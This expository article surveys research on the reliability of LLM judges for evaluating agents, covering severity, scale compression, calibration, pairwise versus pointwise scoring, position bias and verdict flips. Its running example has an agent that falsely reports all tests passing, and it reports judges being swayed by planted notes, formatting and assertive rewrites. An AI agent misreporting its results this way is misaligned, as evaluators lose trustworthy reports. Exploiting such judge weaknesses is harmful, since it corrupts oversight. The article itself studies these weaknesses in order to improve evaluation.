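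In follow-up tests with one judge, a note's effect on the verdict grew as its wording went from "might" to "definitely", and it was larger when the note was attributed to a domain expert than to an earlier LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text of the same length. A developer who passes an earlier reviewer's opinion to the judge may therefore influence the verdict, even if the judge can run the tests itself.

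### What a written reason proves

A judge's stated reason can be plausible without having caused the verdict. In the label experiment, the prompt required the judge to give its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice.

Asking for reasons first lets them influence the verdict but does not guarantee that they will. The judges that Brown and colleagues tested had to investigate before deciding. A panel of three models then classified the cases in which the note turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In 67 to 75% of these cases for the two Claude judges, the judge stated the right conclusion in its own words, then reversed its verdict to match the note, so checking only the findings would not have revealed the error.

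A judge's statement that it ignored a cue is equally weak evidence. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, says the claim does not affect its assessment, and picks the better answer. The statement is believable only because claimed majorities rarely changed this judge's verdicts across hundreds of pairs.

Any design that relies on a judge's written reasons therefore needs a test that changes the suspected cause of the verdict. Suppose a judge picks Agent B and explains that its work is more thorough. The developer can rewrite both reports as plain prose, keep everything else fixed, and ask the judge again several times. If the judge now usually picks Agent A, the formatting decided the original verdict, even though the judge cited thoroughness. If it still picks Agent B, the developer can correct the false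 claim about the tests and see whether the verdict changes.

### When presentation is part of quality

A judge can legitimately prefer an output for its presentation. A client may be unable to use a market survey that is accurate but badly organized, and a colleague who has to maintain the date module benefits from clear documentation. Soumik found the strongest preference for markdown on technical and factual questions, where lists and code blocks may help the reader.

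The developer therefore has to decide how much presentation should count, and judges weigh it differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as correctness, clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons analyzed. Many disagreements thus seem to be about which attributes matter most, although agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

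Cao and colleagues describe each judge's priorities with a weight w for each attribute:

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Here d indicates which answer has more of an attribute, and b is a constant. In an invented example based on the date bug, d is +1 if Agent A has more of the attribute and −1 if Agent B does, and b is 0. Agent A leads on correctness, which has a weight of 1.0, and Agent B leads on formatting and detail, which have weights of 0.6 and 0.7. The sum is −0.3, so the judge picks Agent A only 43% of the time, even though it rates A's fix as more correct. Raising the weight on correctness to 3.0 increases that to 85%.

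A rubric (a list of criteria in the judge's prompt) can specify which features count. But if it names only correctness and clarity, the judge still chooses the weights. Cao and colleagues instead learned the weights from reference labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. When both methods used the same six attributes, learned weights did better than a rubric for three of four judges and about equally well for the fourth.

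A developer without labels to learn from can still write down which criteria take priority when they conflict. For the date bug, the rubric could state that a working fix always beats a broken one, that a false claim about the tests is a serious fault, and that clarity decides only between two working fixes. Agent A would then win, however good Agent B's report looks. For the market survey, clarity might deserve much more weight. Repeating the markdown test with the rubric in the prompt would show whether the judge follows it.

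## Can a judge's scores and stated confidence be taken at face value?

Suppose a judge rates Agent A's fix for a date bug 6 out of 10 and Agent B's 5, and reports that it is 90% sure A's is better. The 6 is misleading if experienced engineers would give the same fix a 9. The 90% is misleading if only 75% of the verdicts the judge gives with that confidence are right. Researchers call a judge "miscalibrated" in either case, but a judge can have one fault without the other.

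### Severity and scale compression

Severity is how far a judge's scores sit, on average, below or above those of human raters. For n outputs with judge scores s and human scores h:

Severity = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − hᵢ)

A negative result means that the judge is harsher than people, and a positive one that it is more lenient. Scores can also sit too close together, a fault known as scale compression. It shows up in the slope b of a straight line fitted to the two sets of scores:

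sᵢ = a + b × hᵢ + errorᵢ

A slope of 1 means the judge's scores rise as fast as people's. If people's scores are spread evenly from 2 to 10, and the judge ranks the outputs in the same order but spreads its scores evenly from 5 to 9, the slope is 0.5. The judge then scores the worst output 3 points too high and the best 1 point too low.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured both faults on student essays, with hypotheses and decision rules fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's 0–1000 scale. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a span of 219 points. The table shows five of the judges.

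| Judge | Severity (points out of 1000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters, so it is uncertain how harsh each judge is in absolute terms. The 219-point span does not depend on the human scores, because every judge scored the same essays.

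In a second collection, two trained raters scored each of 1,400 English essays. In each of its four sets, the two raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range, while the averages of eleven judges spanned 15 to 33%. This comparison is a little unfair because the range of eleven averages is bound to be wider than the gap between two, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was still 8 to 15 times the value implied by the two raters.

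Severity also depends on the prompt and the model version. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed how the judges ranked by severity, though rewording the Portuguese one did not. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points. A developer who scored last month's agent with 4.5 and this month's with 4.6 could therefore record a decline caused only by the change of judge. Averaging several calls does not solve this, because it makes a judge's score more stable but leaves it just as far from the human score.

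If the same judge scores both agents with the same prompt, a constant offset in its scores doesn't change the difference between them. The offset matters much more when a score has to meet a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite their passing scores from human graders.

### Why a good correlation can hide the problem

Researchers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. All twelve judges in the essay audit had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so this check would barely distinguish the most lenient from the harshest. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive constant, leaves the correlation unchanged. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. A judge that gives 2, 3 and 4 where people give 7, 8 and 9 has a correlation of 1 by either measure.

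Two judges' scores can also correlate well and still support different conclusions. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users' emotional attachment to them, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 scored 800 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, but they disagreed on 10 of 24 planned tests of whether a particular kind of pressure from the user made a particular chatbot worse. In seven of those 10, the effects were in opposite directions. Claude gave 52% of the chatbots' replies a score of 0 and GPT-5.2 gave only 9% that score, which left less room in GPT-5.2's scores for a well-behaved chatbot to get worse. But the judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, so the ranking was much more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

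Subtracting a judge's average offset from its scores cannot undo compression. In the example with a slope of 0.5, the judge's scores are 1 point too high on average. Subtracting that point leaves the worst output's score 2 points too high and the best output's score 2 points too low.

The essay judges seem to compress their scores toward the middle of the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artifact. Some essays reach the top fifth because a human rater was generous, and a second rater would tend to score those lower too. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other, so evaluators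 need to check for it on their own task.

A better correction matches the spread of the scores as well as their average, where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation:

Corrected score = μ_human + (σ_human / σ_judge) × (s − μ_judge)

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to correct LLM judges' ratings of recorded conversations. They measured how far the judges' scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the human scores. With 32 randomly chosen conversations for calibration, shifting all the judges' scores by a constant reduced this distance only from 0.70 to 0.66, while matching the mean and spread of the human scores reduced it to 0.51.

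Neither correction changes the order of a judge's scores, so the judge gets no better at telling good work from bad. Züfle and colleagues also applied their correction to 200 phone calls in which an AI system or a person handled a flight booking. It brought the judges' scores onto a similar scale. But always choosing the shorter call identified the more capable agent 65% of the time, and none of the judges, all fairly small models, did as well.

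### Accepting bad work

An average can also hide which outputs a judge gets wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and human experts checked the feedback from six of them. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (the true positive rate, TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (the true negative rate, TNR). Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

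Overall accuracy conceals the bias because few of the outputs were invalid. If g is the share of valid outputs:

Accuracy = g × TPR + (1 − g) × TNR

About 92.5% of the feedback was valid, so a judge that accepted everything would be about 92.5% accurate. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be slightly less accurate, at 91%.

The bias also shrinks the differences between agents. The share of an agent's outputs that a judge accepts is:

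Share accepted = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Suppose 90% of one agent's outputs are valid and 60% of another's. With the same rates as before, the judge accepts about 94% of the first agent's work and 88% of the second's, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 6. The better agent still leads, but confirming this would take many more tasks.

This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. Jain and colleagues make the same assumption, which they acknowledge is strong, when they correct the bias by regression on human labels. If one agent hides its mistakes better, as Agent B does by claiming that all tests pass, the judge could accept more of the worse agent's work than of the better one's.

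More capable judges may have less of this bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate in the study, 53.5%, although it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra accepted 97% of correct answers to factual questions and rejected 80% of the false ones. But it could check each answer against supporting evidence, which makes the task easier, so the improvement may not be due to the model.

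These lenient verdicts seem to conflict with the harsh essay scores, and other work on graded scales also finds judges harsh. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that three LLM judges gave lower scores than the human raters on six of seven datasets. However, a judge can withhold top marks from good work and still overlook errors in bad work, which would appear as a narrower range of scores on a graded scale.

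*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how judges overlook errors. Four judges scored high-school students' math exam solutions, and none matched the expert's score more than 38% of the time, whereas two human graders matched on 82% of a sample. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 solutions. In 26 of these it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning the student had not written down. In another 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

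### Using the whole distribution of scores

A judge that scores on a scale from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely score and discard the rest. They can instead take the average, weighting each score k by its probability p(k):

Mean score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose the judge gives Agent A's fix a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and Agent B's a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie if only that score is used. The mean scores are 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, which correctly puts A ahead.

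*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without giving explanations, the mean raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84% to 88%.

Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's top scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct answer. Using the mean gave the right answer in 72% of these ties, which adds about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points.

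Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring reduces the benefit of using the mean of its score distribution. Once the model has written an explanation, it puts most of the probability on the score that fits that explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one. When judges gave scores and the mean was used, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller models that had to name a winner directly often did much worse without an explanation.

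The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and the four judges Wang and colleagues tested are now old. It also doesn't correct for severity, because if a judge's whole distribution is two points too low, its mean will be two points too low as well.

### When confidence matches accuracy

A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

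ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 75% of those right. It reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 55% of those right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, an average gap of 11 percentage points. The judge is overconfident in both groups, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because it uses absolute values.

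A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. For example, a judge that reports 70% on every verdict and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its wrong verdicts have the same confidence as its right ones. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

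An overall ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge states 80% confidence in every verdict but is right on 95% of short reports and 65% of long ones. If there are equally many of each, the ECE is again 0. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately within groups and reports the worst result.

The simplest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it, but one can also read the probability that the model assigned to its verdict as it wrote it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, with the probabilities grouped into equally weighted bins. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the internal ones, which were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2. But the stated probabilities were still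 unreliable. When the judge gave answer A a 60 to 80% chance of being better, A was better only 46% of the time.

Earlier advice favored a judge's internal probabilities over its stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 models and found that stated confidence is the better signal for leading proprietary models released after 2025.

Evaluators can also ask several judges and treat their agreement as a measure of confidence. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the entropy of the votes, which is zero when the panel is unanimous and highest when it splits evenly. This measure is reliable only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, because judges that all make the same mistake will agree on the wrong verdict.

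### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

Good confidence estimates let an evaluator use an inexpensive judge for easy cases and a better one for hard cases. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a commercial typed decision model from the company TypeSafe, which returns probabilities instead of text. Its confidence q is the largest of these probabilities:

q = max(p_A, p_B)

For pairs, JEV's probabilities are averaged over both orders. If JEV gives Agent A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 75% when A comes second, the average is 85%. With a threshold of 90%, that is too low, so the pair goes to a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, which decides without seeing JEV's verdict.

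JEV's confidence tracked its accuracy. On 4,850 judgments from three public benchmarks, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when it was 1. JEV and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate at confidence of 0.9 or above (94.7% and 94.4%), but GPT-6 was more accurate below 0.9 (75.0%, against 67.7% for JEV).

Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 using 96 labeled pairs, then applied it to 1,610 others, from RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench. They also ran the procedure live on 570 pairs from two new workloads, for which they chose stricter thresholds using 100 labeled pairs from each.

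| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Share sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both benchmarks (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 32% | 41% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because JEV was confident and right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. On the harder pairs, the combination roughly matched GPT-6 but saved less money because JEV was unsure more often.

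Rao and Callison-Burch are more skeptical that such a combination improves accuracy. They found JEV's probabilities fairly well calibrated on yes/no criteria, with an ECE of 0.06 to 0.10. But on JEV's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, 96% of the verdicts from three inexpensive LLM judges repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. A second judge cannot correct an error it shares, and a confident error never reaches the second judge anyway. Their best combination of JEV with these judges was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. In both studies, the main benefit was lower cost.

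A judge's confidence is least reliable when the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. In such pairs, JEV was wrong on 17% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 5% when the two answers had the same style. Agent B's report is a case of the first kind, and a developer who trusted every verdict above 0.9 might never send it to the stronger judge.

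A judge's confidence can also be useless as a guide to its accuracy. Li and colleagues asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general answers contained false claims, with no reference to check against. The judges were right only 54 to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. For JEV, the AUROC was 0.50, so no confidence threshold would have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

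Neither study tested JEV on agents' trajectories, and a threshold that works on one kind of task may fail on another. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the stronger judge, the same selection procedure chose a threshold of 0.7. That worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs. Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labeled examples from the evaluator's own workload and allowing for the uncertainty of such a small sample.

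## Is comparing two outputs more reliable than scoring each one?

A judge whose scores are too harsh or too bunched together might still pick the better of two outputs, so many evaluators ask for a direct comparison instead of scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several judges, describes pairwise comparison as generally more stable and closer to human judgment than scoring on a fixed scale.

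A judge's severity is a reason to compare two outputs directly only when the judge or the prompt might change between separate scores. If both stay the same, severity affects the two scores alike and cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one from the other, just as it does in a direct comparison.

Ties are a better reason to compare outputs directly. If a judge gives both fixes for the date bug a 7, the scores don't show which is better, even if the judge would pick Agent A's fix when shown the two side by side.

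### How much a direct comparison recovers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests this on a common use of judges, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. The main dataset has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a stored quality label served as the reference. The main measure is how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieves:

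Recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

If random picks have an average quality of 0.70, the best answers 0.90 and the judge's picks 0.75, recovery is 25%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but recovery was only 21%. Most of the variation in the scores (74%) was between prompts. A judge can raise its correlation by giving high scores to all the answers on prompts that every model answers well, but this doesn't help it choose among those answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different values on its 100-point scale, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

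The same model then compared answers directly on 7,000 pairs.

| Format | Ties | Agreement with reference, without ties | Agreement, ties counted as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5 gave both answers the same score but the reference favored one. When it compared the answers directly, it chose a winner in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could therefore distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. The recovery figures make both formats look somewhat better than they are, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

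The advantage is less certain with more than two candidates. In a smaller test, the judge compared every pair among four answers to a prompt, six comparisons in all, and the answer with the best record won. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12% this way and 26% with separate scores, over 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 69% by comparing and 80% by scoring, over 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 80% is so far above its 21% on the main dataset that the 40 prompts are very unlikely to be typical. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, comparing recovered 51% and scoring 21%, but nearly all of those prompts lacked some of the six comparisons.

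### When comparison makes a judge worse

Comparing two outputs side by side may also draw a judge's attention to their most visible differences. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) liken this to a job interview in which the more fluent speaker beats the stronger engineer. They tested judges on both pairwise comparison and individual scoring, using LLMBar's 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows four judges' accuracy, along with results for PRePair, a remedy described below.

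| Judge | Misleading pairs: separate scores | Misleading pairs: comparison | Misleading pairs: PRePair | MT-Bench: separate scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

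All four judges were more accurate on the misleading pairs when they scored each answer separately, and more accurate on MT-Bench when they compared the two answers. When GPT-3.5 compared misleading pairs, the attractive answer misled it so often that it did worse than chance. The accuracy lost by comparing these pairs shrinks as judges improve, from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, and may be smaller still for current models.

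The MT-Bench test put scoring at a slight disadvantage because the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie. Jeong and colleagues therefore also tested 358 ordinary pairs without ties, using the probability-weighted mean score, which rarely ties. Comparison still led by 4 to 12 points.

The researchers read a judge's explanations for 100 incorrect verdicts on misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but picked it anyway. So the judge often had the relevant facts but weighed them wrongly.

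PRePair tries to prevent this by separating the analysis from the comparison:

1. The judge analyzes output A without seeing output B.
2. It analyzes output B without seeing output A.
3. It uses the two analyses to decide which output is better.

In one case, the prompt was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer listed applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it first analyzed the list alone, it noted that the prompt called for a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

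Across six judges, PRePair raised accuracy on the misleading pairs by an average of 11 percentage points. (The 24.48% that Jeong and colleagues report is the average relative gain.) The improvement was large for weak judges and only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. A control used the same format but let the judge see both outputs while it wrote each analysis. GPT-4o-mini reached 68.7% in the control and 78.1% with PRePair, so the benefit came mainly from isolating the outputs rather than from writing more. On MT-Bench, PRePair was slightly worse than plain comparison for two of the four judges in the table and about equal for the others.

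PRePair uses three calls to compare two outputs, one to analyze each output and one to compare them, while a plain comparison uses one. An evaluator can reuse the analyses across comparisons, so with ten agents, each task requires ten analyses and 45 comparisons, only ten more calls than plain comparison.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness by recording which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then rewriting the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and in 9% when it scored them separately. The pairwise verdicts combined results from both answer orders, so position bias is an unlikely explanation. Larger judges were no more resistant. Llama 3.3 70B reversed its preference in 38% of pairwise cases,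 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did so in 33%. However, all four judges were open models from 2024, and some rewrites may have improved the answer.

A low reversal rate also doesn't prove good judgment, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would never reverse a preference. But Tripathi and colleagues had the judges assess pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was correct. Separate scores tied in 85 to 93% of these pairs, while direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7%, even though the prompt offered a tie as an option.

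This reluctance to declare a tie explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A judge that has to look for a difference often picks the better answer when there is one, as GPT-5 did on the pairs with tied scores. But if the answers are equally good, the judge has to choose between them for an irrelevant reason.

### How often the verdict changes on repetition

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

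Flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict / all votes)

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but it varied widely between questions. About a third of the questions had a flip rate of zero, and for each judge 8 of the 29 questions (28%) had a rate above 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a tie is a third option.

An evaluator can reduce this noise by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. A single call matched the majority of all 50 calls 87% of the time. Three calls raised this to 90%, and 11 calls raised it to 95%. On the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and on the hardest, even 50 calls were too few to reach 95%.

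Close comparisons take many more votes to settle. If a judge picks Agent A 80% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes will favor A about 99% of the time. If it picks A 55% of the time, a majority of 11 will favor A only 63% of the time. Even a stable majority shows only which agent the judge tends to pick, and that choice can still be wrong.

Yagubyan's figures come from a demanding test. Both answers were good, averaging over 9 out of 10, and the judges were small models. They also ran at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's wording vary from call to call. At a temperature of 0, which should remove most of this variation, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

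Newer judges still vary at that setting. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed baseline answer on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, repeating each comparison ten times. Two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts in 0.13% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most pairs got the same verdict every time, but among the pairs where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, about 40% of repeat comparisons gave different verdicts.

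Much of this noise averages out in a ranking. Gemini's top one, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

Scoring answers separately does not avoid the problem. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.2 to 0.4. Ayyagari also had the judges score answers separately on MT-Bench and checked which of two models came out ahead. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the result changed between runs in 14.7% of cases, about four times its rate for direct comparisons on Arena-Hard. That ratio is only a rough guide because the benchmarks differ, but neither study provides evidence that separate scoring is more consistent.

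### Why repeating a call does not remove position bias

A random flip can happen while the prompt stays exactly the same, whereas position bias depends on the order of the outputs. The Bradley–Terry model can represent both, with d for the judge's preference for Agent A's output based on its content and f for a bonus that goes to whichever output comes first:

P(judge picks A, A shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + f))

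P(judge picks A, A shown second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − f))

Suppose d is 0.5, so the judge slightly prefers Agent A's fix, and f is 1.5. The judge then picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. If the evaluator asks 11 times in the same order and takes the majority, A almost always wins when it comes first, but B wins about 95% of the time when A comes second. Repetition makes each verdict look reliable even though the winner depends on the order.

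Splitting the calls evenly between the two orders gives A an average of 57.5% of the votes. In this model, that average is above 50% exactly when d is positive, so the bonus for coming first no longer changes which output the judge favors on average. The votes still vary randomly, and with a split this close, it would take about 70 of them for the majority to favor A 95% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to swap the order to remove the bias and repeat the calls to reduce the noise, or else withhold a verdict when the two orders disagree.

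Yagubyan's flip rates combine position bias with random variation, because the order of the answers varied at random across the 50 calls. Ayyagari always showed the baseline answer first, so those figures reflect only random variation. A judge with very little random variation can still be badly biased. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge when comparisons were repeated, but it also had the strongest position bias.

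### When the reading method creates the bias

The measured bias also depends on how the evaluator extracts the verdict. Evaluators usually let the judge write its reply and then find the verdict in the text. Another method uses less compute: it takes whichever verdict label, such as X or Y, is more likely to be the first token of the reply. This always produces a verdict, even if the judge would have started its reply with something else, such as an analysis.

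*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the methods on five small open judges, using 620 pairs from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar. The judges were told to reply with a single character. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a verdict, but on 12 to 49% of JudgeBench pairs, the three Qwen3 judges did not begin with one for at least one order of the two outputs.

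On 924 such pairs, the first-token method's verdict changed with the order of the outputs 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply. In 827 of the 829 pairs that flipped under the first-token method, it chose whichever output came first both times. Across all of JudgeBench, the first-token method raised Qwen3-8B's order inconsistency from 51% to 73%.

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test conditions. A method that always selects the first position is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing, and the judges were already close to that on these pairs. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem, and one who measured position bias would blame the judge for an error that came largely from the reading method.

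Even a verdict in the first token can be misleading. On up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge began with a verdict, it then argued for the other answer. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge begins with a verdict. This rate depends on small details. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, it rose from 51% to 68% when the labels changed from X and Y to 1 and 2.

A judge that often changes its verdict when two outputs are swapped can still rank outputs well. Brocai and Becker tested six judges on two sets of school texts with human ratings. On one set, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after a swap on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges and both sets, consistency on pairs that people rated far apart strongly predicted ranking accuracy (a correlation of 0.90), but consistency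 on close pairs did not (0.25). An evaluator choosing a judge should therefore look at verdict changes on pairs with a clear winner.

### When to use each format

Direct comparison is the better choice when two outputs for the same task are close in quality and the evaluator only needs to know which is better. For example, two competent market surveys would probably tie if scored separately, and no single criterion determines which is better. The evaluator should still run the comparison in both orders and allow a tie, although the judge may rarely choose one.

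Scoring each output separately is better when an output has to meet a standard, because Agent A's fix can beat Agent B's even if neither works. Separate scoring is also safer when the task has a clear requirement and an output could look impressive without meeting it, especially if the judge is a small model. In that situation, PRePair is a compromise that still produces a winner.

Sometimes a judge has only one output to assess. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that must accept or reject each step of an agent's run before the agent continues. Pairs can still help in training. For each labeled response, the researchers had another model write a version that deserved the opposite label, and they trained Qwen3-8B on both the pairs and the single responses. Its average F1 score, which accounts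 for missed cases and false alarms, rose from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100 across six yes/no criteria, although it judged only single responses in the test.

Scoring needs far fewer calls than comparison to rank many agents, and it always produces a consistent order. Comparisons can in principle form a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but Brocai and Becker found practically no such cycles. Much more often, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This is reasonable if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one. The number of calls is therefore a stronger objection to comparison than the risk of cycles.

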